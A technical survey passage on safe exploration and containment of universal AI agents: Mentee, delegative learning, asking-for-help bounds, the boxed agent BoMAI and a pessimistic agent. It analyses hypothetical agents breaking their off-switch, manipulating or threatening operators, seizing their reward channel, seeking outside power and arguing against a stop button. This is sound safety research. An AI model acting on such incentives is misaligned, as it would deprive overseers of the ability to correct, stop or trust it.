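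Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it isn't, because it may stop exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give an example with two actions in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. The first action always yields a reward of 1/2. The second yields 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent gives a weight of one half to the hypothesis that it will always yield 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. But suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0. That hypothesis now has a weight of 102/103, and one more try is worth at most 0.46. The agent never tries again, so if the second action starts yielding 1 at step 1,000, the agent won't find out.

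Meulemans and colleagues describe added exploration as a remedy. With Thompson sampling, for instance, an agent draws a world-model at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that model were true, which yields weak asymptotic optimality. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called Inq that achieves strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments, provided its horizon is bounded. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

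A year later the same three researchers proved that this success is dangerous. Their theorem assumes that in the true environment the agent's value never approaches 1, so nothing it does brings near-maximal reward for ever. They call this assumption No Heaven. Under it, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then for any event $E$, with probability one, $E$ either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$.

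If $E$ is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or eventually becomes unable to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can nearly always find some way to destroy itself. The theorem also covers every other event, and "the off-switch permanently stops working" is a more informative choice of $E$ for corrigibility. An asymptotically optimal agent will break the switch at some point unless people keep it so far out of reach that opportunities to break it do not keep recurring.

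The proof shows that such an agent must carry out every computable plan in every recurring situation infinitely often. Suppose it carried out some plan in a recurring situation only finitely many times, say 20. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the 21st attempt and then pay full reward for ever. A program can describe this environment, so the agent must approach the optimum there too. But the agent never makes the 21st attempt, so it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second, it keeps getting less than the available value of 1, so its shortfall never vanishes, which contradicts its optimality. If one of these plans has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving is about one half after 69 attempts and about 1 per cent after 459, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue.

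Much the same conclusion holds for weakly optimal agents, but the theorem then covers only situations that recur in a positive fraction of all steps. For the existing asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq and the Thompson sampler, the conclusion holds even without the No Heaven assumption.

The theorem does not specify when this happens, which depends on how fast exploration declines. Suppose each exploratory action has a 1 per cent chance of ending in a trap.

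| Chance of exploring at step $t$ | Expected exploratory acts in a million steps | Survival after a million steps | Survival in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t$ | 14.4 | 0.87 | 0 |
| $1/t^2$ | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With the first schedule, survival tends to zero but takes about $10^{30}$ steps to fall to one half, which a designer could accept. But neither schedule explores enough to learn a general environment. The second produces fewer than two exploratory acts on average in total, and the first of them comes at step 1, when the agent knows nothing. The first schedule can still miss rare opportunities. If some feature of the world is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent exploring with probability $1/t$ has a 29 per cent chance of never exploring at any of those steps. Slower decline doesn't solve this in general, because an agent following any such fixed schedule can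 miss a still rarer feature. An agent that must not miss anything therefore has to explore far more than the agents in the table, and it runs the risk each time it explores.

New universal agents still aim at this kind of guarantee. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, which predicts the returns of actions directly, without a separate model of the environment. If its hypotheses contain a grain of truth, its value is guaranteed to eventually stay within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The proof above seems to apply to AIQI too, if the guarantee covers the imagined environments and the best value in the real one stays more than $\varepsilon$ below 1.

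AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks more sensible given the risk of irreversible mistakes, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable. But it doesn't guarantee safety, because AIXI stops when it expects too little reward from exploring further, which may be before or after a fatal mistake.

### Mentee: leaving exploration to a person

Cohen and colleagues respond with Mentee, an agent that never explores by itself. Mentee maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, as AIXI does, except at steps where it hands control to a mentor. It keeps separate weights over possible environments and possible mentor policies, and it updates the policy weights only after watching the mentor act. The probability that Mentee hands over control depends on how much it expects to learn from doing so.

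Two theorems show that, with probability one, the chance of a handover tends to zero and Mentee's value in the limit is at least the mentor's. They require a computable environment, a mentor whose policy is among Mentee's hypotheses, priors with finite entropy (a finite amount of initial uncertainty) and a bounded horizon, which a constant discount factor provides.

The first result follows from the finite entropy. If the chance of a handover stayed above some fixed level forever, Mentee would keep gaining information at a steady rate, but there is only a finite amount to gain. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it correctly predicts what would happen with the mentor in charge. It also correctly predicts the consequences of its own policy, because it observes them. It picks the policy with the highest predicted value, so it can't keep doing worse than the mentor without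 noticing and changing its policy.

The mentor need not be an expert, and Mentee can do better than the mentor. In the experiment, the researchers placed several agents in a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares held dispensers that paid a reward of 1 three times out of four, the nearest at least five moves from the start. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee had a higher average reward than the mentor and three exploring agents (Inq, the Thompson sampler and BayesExp), which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about one step out of 15.

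The world in this example is small and the mentor knows every danger in it. Outside such cases, the theorems leave large gaps. Cohen and colleagues write that there is "no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole". Mentee never takes a risk in order to learn, but it may walk into a trap because it wrongly expects reward there. The performance theorem would still hold, because it again compares the two values from the present history onward, so a Mentee in the ravine only has to match a mentor in the same ravine. The theorems also give no date by which handovers become rare, and even if the probability of a query tends to zero, the total number of queries can be infinite.

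### Delegating in a small world

Vanessa Kosoy had already proved a stronger kind of bound for a much smaller class of environments in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The bound compares the agent with the best policy from the first step, so it counts everything the agent loses by falling into a trap. The environments have a finite number of states and actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent has $N$ hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the human advisor behaves.

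Let $Q^0(s,a)$ be the best long-run value that remains possible after action $a$ in state $s$, for an agent so patient that its discount factor approaches 1. An action is safe if no other action in that state has a higher $Q^0$. An unsafe action therefore destroys some value permanently, which is an exact version of the notion of a trap. The advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

- the advisor never takes an unsafe action;
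- the advisor takes a long-run optimal action with a probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

Such an advisor may still perform poorly. If only one of ten harmless levers gives a reward, an advisor who pulls levers at random meets both conditions for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would earn a tenth of the possible reward, while Kosoy's agent learns to pull the right lever.

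The algorithm divides time into intervals and repeats three steps.

1. At the start of an interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and adopts a policy that is optimal under it.
2. Before each action, the agent checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in that state. If so, the agent acts. If even one hypothesis rules it out, the advisor chooses instead.
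3. The agent updates the weights on what it has seen and discards every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If the hypothesis it was following goes, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates when there is none.

The check works because the advisor never enters a trap. As long as the true hypothesis remains in the pool, any action that passes the check is one the real advisor might take, so it is safe. The agent can therefore avoid traps without working out why an action is dangerous.

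Delegation is also informative, because the agent delegates when its hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do, and the advisor's answer shifts weight between them. Each delegation yields, on average, information of at least order $\eta\varepsilon$, and the agent can gain at most $\ln N$ in total. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most a constant times $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$.

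The agent can enter a trap only after discarding the true hypothesis, and the chance of that is at most $\eta(N-1)$, where $\eta$ is the threshold. Making $\eta$ ten times smaller makes this bound ten times smaller, but the agent may need to ask ten times as many questions. With ten hypotheses, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the chance is at most 9 per cent and the formula gives about 2,300 delegations. With $\eta=0.001$, the chance is at most 0.9 per cent and the agent may need 23,000.

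If the designer lets $\eta$ shrink at the right rate as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the regret satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\gamma)< C\left(N^6\,\ln N\left(\tfrac1\varepsilon+|\mathcal A|\right)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

Regret here is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $\bar t$ measures how damaging a recoverable mistake is, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, much more slowly than the agent's horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

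Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until its right side falls below 1. With $C=1$, five actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\bar t=1$ and ten hypotheses, this takes a horizon of about 70 million steps. With a hundred hypotheses, it takes two million times as long. Kosoy remarks that other kinds of bound are surely possible, so these figures reflect the proof more than the agent. The designer also has to fix the discount factor in advance. The advisor's behaviour depends only on the present state, so the result doesn't cover an agent that corrupts its own advisor.

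### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A finite list of states lets the agent eventually ask about each of them. Real situations hardly ever repeat exactly, and Benjamin Plaut and his co-authors study what happens when every input may be new. In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent receives an input $x_t$ at each of $T$ steps and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the action that the mentor's fixed policy $\pi^m$ would take. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ of an action $y_t$ is the chance that it causes no catastrophe at that step. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of getting through all $T$ steps, and the regret is

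$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The usual goal in learning theory is for average regret to vanish as $T$ grows, but here total regret must vanish, because even one catastrophe can't be undone. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

To learn anything about a new input, the agent must be able to carry over what it learned from a similar one. The researchers call this local generalization. If $x$ and $x'$ are two inputs, then using the mentor's action for $x'$ in situation $x$ costs at most $L$ times the distance between them:

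$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

If the number of queries grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret tends to 1, so in the worst case the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in the next. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, $L=1$ and 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections never get a query. The agent guesses wrong in about half of these, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average, but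 together they reduce the chance of avoiding a catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

Limiting how complicated the mentor can be avoids this problem. Plaut and colleagues show that the total regret and the rate of queries both go to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class and one of two conditions holds.

- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For policies of the form "yes above some cut-off, no below it" it is 1. "Not too concentrated" means that no region of inputs is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.
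- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that the best learner makes before it has identified the policy, when an adversary picks the inputs. The cut-off policies fail this test, because the adversary can always choose an input close to the cut-off.

These are the conditions under which learning is possible when there is no danger of catastrophe. With the mentor and local generalization, the same conditions on the class are enough even when catastrophe is possible.

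The algorithm keeps weights on the policies in the class, follows one drawn according to those weights, and occasionally queries the mentor at random to update them, which keeps the number of mistakes low. To limit the harm from each remaining mistake, it also queries the mentor whenever the present input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action the algorithm is about to take. The total risk is roughly the number of mistakes times the harm from each, and the designer can choose the distance threshold so that this product goes to zero.

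*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from survival to reward. The agent's actions now change which states it reaches, there are no resets, and the regret compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches heaven and the agent reaches hell, the agent loses a full unit of reward at every later step. The main step of the proof shows that an algorithm with total risk $R$ in the earlier model has a regret of at most $(T+1)R$ in this one. Roughly, $R$ limits how far the agent's path can diverge from the mentor's, and diverging loses the agent at most one unit of reward per step. If $R$ tends to zero, the average regret does too.

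With $n$ for the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, both the regret and the number of queries grow like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

apart from a logarithm and constants. The share of steps with a query therefore falls like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and the dimension makes an enormous difference.

| Dimensions $n$ | Share of steps with a query at $T$ = one million | Steps until the share is 1 per cent |
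|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ |

Plaut and colleagues say that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large $n$ and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm starts with no data and learns only from queries, so an initial set of demonstrations could improve the figures considerably. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which nobody has.

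*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask but can abstain from acting. Abstaining works when inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. But if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out when acting is better than abstaining, and its average regret can't vanish.

### Why the bounds stop short of all computable environments

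The results differ in what the agent must know beforehand and in the standard it has to meet.

| Result | World | Hypotheses | Human | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee, by Cohen and colleagues | Any computable environment | Must include the true environment and the mentor's policy | Any mentor | The mentor, from the present history, in the limit |
| Kosoy | Finitely many states and actions | $N$ joint hypotheses about world and advisor | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | The best policy, from the start |
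| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | New input at each step | Policy class of finite VC or Littlestone dimension | Any fixed policy in the class | The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Infinitely many states, all visible | The same | The same | The mentor's total reward, from the start |

Only Mentee's theorems apply to an agent as general as AIXI, and they contain no time bound. The proofs for the other algorithms each fail at a different point when the algorithm is run with the universal prior.

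Kosoy's regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses, and AIXI's hypotheses are programs, of which there are infinitely many. Weights that favour short programs don't directly help, because the algorithm discards every hypothesis whose weight is below $\eta$. With $\eta=0.001$, it would discard every program of ten bits or more before the first action. It would keep a true environment of 1,000 bits only if $\eta$ were below $2^{-1000}$, and the number of delegations grows like $1/\eta$. The definition of a safe action is also a problem, because it uses long-run values $Q^0$ that are certain to exist in Kosoy's setting because the states and actions are finite. In AIXI's framework, the state is in effect the whole history, which never recurs.

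A program can contain a table of any answers to any finite list of inputs, so the class of all computable policies has infinite VC dimension and includes every mentor in the impossibility proof. A typical pattern of safe actions over 10,000 sections takes about 10,000 bits to write down. A universal learner could still learn any one of these mentors eventually, because each has some positive weight, but the number of questions it needs depends on the length of the mentor's program, so no single query rate covers them all.

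Local generalization fails too. In some computable environments, one wrong letter in a password changes everything that follows. In the environment imagined in the proof that curiosity kills, the 20th and 21st attempts at a plan may look almost identical, yet one brings the usual result and the other endless reward. For any measure that places two histories close together, some program gives them opposite outcomes. If a designer instead counts no two histories as close, every situation is unfamiliar and the agent has to ask at every step.

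## The boxed agent that learns not to seek outside power

An agent that must handle every computable environment cannot assume that similar histories are equally safe, but its designers can limit what it would gain from a dangerous plan. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter applied this idea to AIXI in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), works in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it can earn before the door opens. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), by the same three researchers, revised BoMAI's prior and extended the analysis.

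### The room and the episode

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. At each step it displays text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts $m$ steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. An operator must lock the door again before starting the next episode.

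BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode alone. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over, and by then BoMAI has received all the reward it was maximising. It therefore has no incentive to seek power outside its box. A program could give the rewards for simple tasks, but Cohen and colleagues include a human operator to judge complex work such as research proposals. They do not count the operator as a safety measure.

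The argument fails if information can leave the room during an episode, so the researchers also designed the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass box and another between the concrete boxes. The outer concrete box has a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, out of the operator's reach, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation, including the operator. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford all this. They also consider signalling with neutrinos, but dismiss it because a human body blocks only about one neutrino every few years.

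### When the mentor takes over

At the start of each episode, BoMAI selects the world-model with the highest posterior weight and follows the policy that earns the most reward according to that model alone. AIXI instead averages over all its models, so it always gives some weight to models in which outside power brings reward. A safety proof for BoMAI only has to show that the selected model is not one of these.

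Like Mentee, whose query rule is much the same, BoMAI never explores by itself. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions, and BoMAI keeps weights on possible mentor policies $\pi$ as well as on world-models $\nu$. Let $w_i(\nu,\pi)$ be the joint weight of a pair before episode $i$, and $w_{i+1}(\nu,\pi)$ its weight after the episode if the mentor leads it. The expected information gain and the probability that the mentor takes over are

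$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\nu,\pi}w_{i+1}(\nu,\pi)\,\ln\frac{w_{i+1}(\nu,\pi)}{w_i(\nu,\pi)}\Big],\qquad p_i=\min\{1,\;\eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i\}.$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ uses BoMAI's own predictions of a mentor-led episode, and the designer picks the constant $\eta$. Suppose two mentor policies are equally likely and one episode would reveal which is right. The expected gain is $\ln 2=0.69$, so with $\eta=0.5$ the mentor takes over with probability 0.35. If BoMAI already assigns 99 per cent probability to one policy, the expected gain is 0.056 and the mentor takes over with probability under 0.03.

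### Why queries become rare

The first theorem bounds how often the mentor has to take over. It assumes that the true environment $\mu$ and the mentor's true policy $\pi^h$ are among BoMAI's hypotheses, and that the prior has finite entropy $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. The proof takes four steps.

1. The mentor leads episode $i$ with probability $p_i$, so BoMAI expects to learn at least $p_i\,\mathrm{IG}_i$ from the episode.
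2. By definition $p_i\le\eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i$, so $\mathrm{IG}_i\ge p_i/\eta$, and the expected gain is at least $p_i^2/\eta$.
3. The expected gains of all episodes add up to at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, because BoMAI cannot learn more than it was unsure of at the start. By its own beliefs, the expected sum of the $p_i^2$ is therefore at most $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$.
4. The true pair has a share of $w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)$ in those beliefs. Dividing by this share turns the bound into one about the real world:

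$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}p_i^2\;\le\;\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)} .$$

With 100 world-models and 10 mentor policies, all equally likely, and $\eta=0.1$, the entropy is $\ln 1000=6.9$ and the true pair has a weight of 1/1000, so the sum is at most 691. The expected number of episodes in which the mentor's chance of taking over is 10 per cent or more is therefore at most 691/0.01, or about 69,000. The mentor also leads on average at most $\sqrt{691\times10^6}$, or about 26,000, of the first million episodes. This is a share of at most 2.6 per cent, and the limit falls to 0.026 per cent after ten billion episodes.

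As with Mentee, the total number of queries can still be infinite. If $p_i=i^{-0.6}$, the squares add up to only 5.6, but the mentor leads about 630 of the first million episodes and continues to be needed indefinitely. Cohen and colleagues say the bound "essentially" means that $p_i$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt i$. The qualifier is necessary because isolated episodes may have a much higher probability. The bound also becomes useless for realistic priors. If the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, the limit on the sum is more than $10^{300}$ times larger.

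### Reaching the mentor's level

The second result is mentor-level performance, measured by expected reward per episode. The reasoning is the same as for Mentee. The total information is finite, so the expected information gain tends to zero, and the leading world-model's predictions become accurate for both the mentor's policy and BoMAI's own. Suppose both predictions are within 0.1 of the truth and the mentor's expected reward is 6. The model then predicts at least 5.9 for the mentor's policy. BoMAI picks the policy with the highest predicted value, so its true expected reward is at least 5.8. This possible shortfall of 0.2 shrinks to zero as the prediction errors do.

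The proof allows this to take a very long time. It shows that if the model's probability for some course of a mentor-led episode is wrong by $\varepsilon$, the expected gain is at least $\tfrac12z^3\varepsilon(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon})^2$, where $z$ is the lowest weight that the true pair ever has. In the example above, even if $z$ is 1/1000, the constants allow about $4\times10^{30}$ episodes with an error of 0.1. BoMAI doesn't know $z$, so it cannot infer from a low query rate how accurate its model is.

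Cohen and colleagues speculate that BoMAI would become vastly better than people because it would draw every possible conclusion from its observations, which no person comes close to doing. They also suggest dismissing the mentor once BoMAI performs well enough, though further improvement would then no longer be guaranteed.

### A prior that penalises memory

Sealing the room makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI also has to believe that it is useless. BoMAI faces the same ambiguity that would lead AIXI to seize its reward channel, because its reward might be the number the operator enters or the number the computer stores. If it is the stored number, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes that number. Observation can't settle which number is the reward, so what BoMAI believes depends on its prior.

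BoMAI's world-models are Turing machines that work in two phases. During an episode, the machine reads actions and writes observations and rewards, but it can use only a short work tape of $\ell$ cells. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but cannot write output. A model in which the outside world is frozen during the episode can postpone all its calculations about that world until the episode ends, but a model in which the current episode's reward depends on outside events has to fit its calculations about those events onto the short tape.

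The prior penalises the length of this tape:

$$w(\nu)\propto\frac{1}{S^2N_S}\,\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2S},\qquad 0<\beta<1 .$$

Here $S$ is the number of internal states of the machine and $N_S$ is the number of machines with that many states. The 2019 version penalised only $\ell$. The later version also counts internal states, because a machine can store information in them, and doubling their number adds as much memory as one more cell. If simulating outside events takes 20 extra cells, a model that does so starts with about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have when $\beta=1/2$, and $10^{-20}$ of it when $\beta=0.1$.

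The penalty also applies to the true model. If that model needs 1,000 cells, reducing $\beta$ from 1/2 to 0.1 lowers its weight $w(\mu)$ from about $10^{-301}$ to about $10^{-1000}$. Because $w(\mu)$ is in the denominator of the exploration bound, a stronger safety penalty makes the bound larger and weakens the guarantee that the agent will soon stop needing the mentor.

### The safety theorem

A world-model is benign if its rewards match some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The operator's typed number is such a feature, and a memory cell that somebody outside could alter is not. The proof rests on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. It states that, with probability one, every model that is not benign but predicts the consequences of BoMAI's policy to within a small enough $\varepsilon$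 uses more episode memory than the true model $\mu$. The theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}P\big(\text{from some episode on, the leading world-model is always benign}\big)=1 .$$

The leading model eventually becomes accurate to within $\varepsilon$. By the assumption, an accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. Such models probably do not keep returning to the lead. If the true model starts with 100 times their combined weight, the chance that they lead infinitely often is at most 1 per cent, and the designer can make this ratio as large as they like by choosing a small enough $\beta$.

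The assumption could fail if a model saved memory by simplifying the room, even though simulating a room and a planet should take more memory than simulating the room alone. For example, if the true model needs 1,000 cells, a model that uses 900 for a rough simulation of the room and 50 for a crude simulation of the outside world needs only 950. The accuracy condition excludes many such models because $\varepsilon$ limits the total disagreement over the whole future, but it does not exclude a model that simplifies only situations that BoMAI's policy never reaches.

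### A test of the memory assumption

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in the September 2019 OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public list of programs that solve standard control problems. For each problem, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network among the neural-network agents that scored above the median. They used the width of the network's widest hidden layer as a proxy for memory, and the number of variables that describe the problem's state as a proxy for the size of the environment. They left out problems where the agent sees raw pixels.

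| Environment | State variables | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

The two columns have a rank correlation of about 0.9, so agents in larger environments tend to have larger networks. This is weak evidence for the assumption, because programmers choose network widths partly by habit, and several of these agents use methods such as deep Q-learning that involve no world-model. The two walking tasks at the bottom have the same number of state variables, but one network is four times as wide as the other, so difficulty matters as well as size. Cohen and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question, and they propose a better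 test that would compare the memory needed for one environment with the memory needed for a second environment that contains the first.

### Is a boxed agent useful?

Michael Cohen presented an early version of BoMAI in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. He paid prizes for good criticism. That version penalised computing time instead of memory, but the main objections apply to both versions.

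BoMAI can do only what an operator can reward without leaving the room. Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if the true answer is yes, BoMAI will say no, because the operator would leave after a yes and the reward would stop. He later suggested a partial remedy, in which the operator gives one reward for the whole episode and BoMAI gains nothing by prolonging it.

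Paul Christiano objected more broadly that BoMAI produces answers that look good to a person but may not be good, and that someone who relied on it would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen replied that an operator can learn over several episodes. A cancer researcher could take a proposal out of the room, test it, and come back better able to judge the next one, or ask in the next episode why the proposal will fail. Dai pointed out that BoMAI's answer to that question is also optimised to convince, so it needs checking too. If every argument has three possible rebuttals, following the rebuttals five levels deep takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 episodes.

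Two variants are meant to improve on this design. The first puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The second replaces reward with a test of the operator's knowledge. After talking to BoMAI, the operator states a probability for some event, and BoMAI's score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to the actual outcome. If the event occurs, raising the operator's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 improves the score from −0.69 to −0.22. BoMAI has no reason to manipulate the event, because its model treats the record of outcomes as independent of its actions. Both variants still need the box, since an unconfined agent could gain by taking over the debate or by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

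### Influence through the operator

Cohen agreed that BoMAI would manipulate the operator's mind if this brought the most reward. Dai put the probability of that above 0.9 if episodes and answers are long enough. He worried less about hypnosis than about a persuasive world view that makes the operator generous. The operator could then spread these ideas outside, and they could do lasting harm to humanity even though BoMAI never aimed to cause it.

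Cohen answered that very surprising outcomes rarely happen unless something is optimising for them, and BoMAI gains nothing from what the operator does after the episode ends. He proposed a second operator who watches the first and can end the episode at any sign of manipulation. If that failed, designers could adjust the setup and try again. Dai replied that repeated attempts raise the risk. If one form of manipulation in 100 is catastrophic, designers who give up after the first incident run a 1 per cent risk, while those who block each form in turn and see 50 incidents run a risk of about 40 per cent. Cohen's argument is a reason to think a deliberate catastrophe is unlikely, but it doesn't include an estimate of the probability of an accidental one.

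BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside the box unless it gets full reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing outside the box. This works if the operator recognises the threat and thinks clearly.

Another commenter argued that an easily manipulated operator is the real reason BoMAI is safe, because BoMAI will never attempt anything harder than the easiest route to full reward. By this reasoning, BoMAI would also never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator, and a stubborn operator would make attacking the box more attractive. Cohen disagreed, because an agent in a secure box has nothing to gain from outside power however stubborn the operator is. But he accepted that the argument depends entirely on the box being secure. The commenter did not trust any box, since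 a superintelligent system may exploit physics that people don't know about.

### Before convergence

The theorem does not specify the episode after which BoMAI's leading model is always benign. Christiano thought this kind of asymptotic safety was easier to achieve than Cohen suggested, as long as nothing goes irreversibly wrong first. In a related exchange, a commenter explained why. BoMAI can act on a false belief that tampering increases its reward only finitely many times, because the belief loses weight each time the tampering fails. However, even one attempt may cause irreversible harm. Cohen replied that his proof does not rely on such trial and error, because the prior makes BoMAI reject the dangerous models without testing them.

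The proof partly supports him. By Ville's inequality, a standard result on likelihood ratios, a 100-to-1 advantage for the true model also means that the chance of a memory-hungry model *ever* taking the lead is at most 1 per cent. But the leading model takes time to become accurate. Until it does, the Space Requirements Assumption does not apply to it, so it could be wrong about the room and still predict rewards for outside power. Letting the mentor run the first episodes does not solve this problem, as Cohen acknowledged, because BoMAI needs experience of its own policy to predict that policy's results accurately.

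He argues informally that BoMAI will learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if mentors demonstrate this, and that knowing this is enough to stop it from seeking outside power. A dangerous plan, by contrast, would require detailed knowledge of a world it never observes directly. This is plausible, but BoMAI could acquire that knowledge quickly if operators tell it a lot about the outside world.

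### Which corrections BoMAI would accept

The door button shows that an agent can lack ambition without being obedient. If ten steps remain in the episode and BoMAI expects a reward of 0.8 from each, pressing the button reduces its expected reward by 8. BoMAI therefore has an incentive to talk the operator out of pressing it, which the second desideratum in "Corrigibility" (2015) forbids. The button still works, because the hardware ends the episode whatever BoMAI prints. A typed order to stop is only an observation, and BoMAI will comply only if doing so increases its expected reward.

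The situation is much better between episodes. BoMAI gives no weight to later episodes, so it has no incentive to prevent or bring about a shutdown, retraining or a change in how people reward it after the current episode ends. People who can wait until then need not expect deliberate resistance, but the operator must still want to make the correction after an hour of talking to BoMAI. Shutdown instructability requires a vigilant human for this reason, and the theorem does not guarantee that the operator will be vigilant.

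The fourth desideratum requires successors to obey shutdown commands too. BoMAI has no incentive to release a successor. But Cohen wrote that he would ask it how to build a safe AI without these limits, and its reward would then depend on whether the operator found the design convincing. If people built that system, the theorem would not cover it.

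## The pessimistic agent that hands control to a mentor

BoMAI is safe only while its room stays sealed. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that works without a sealed room, in an environment nearly as general as AIXI's. The agent judges each plan by the worst result it considers plausible, and it hands control to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better. Its designers do not have to list the disasters it should avoid. The mentor explores on the agent's behalf because, as Cohen and colleagues proved, an agent that explored enough to become optimal everywhere would eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

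### One step of the agent

Like Mentee, the agent keeps separate weights on world-models and on policies the mentor may be following. The designer sets the degree of pessimism by choosing a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following.

1. It ranks the world-models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal M_t^\beta$.
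2. It values each policy by the lowest value that any model in the set gives it, and finds the policy $\pi^\beta$ for which this worst value is highest:
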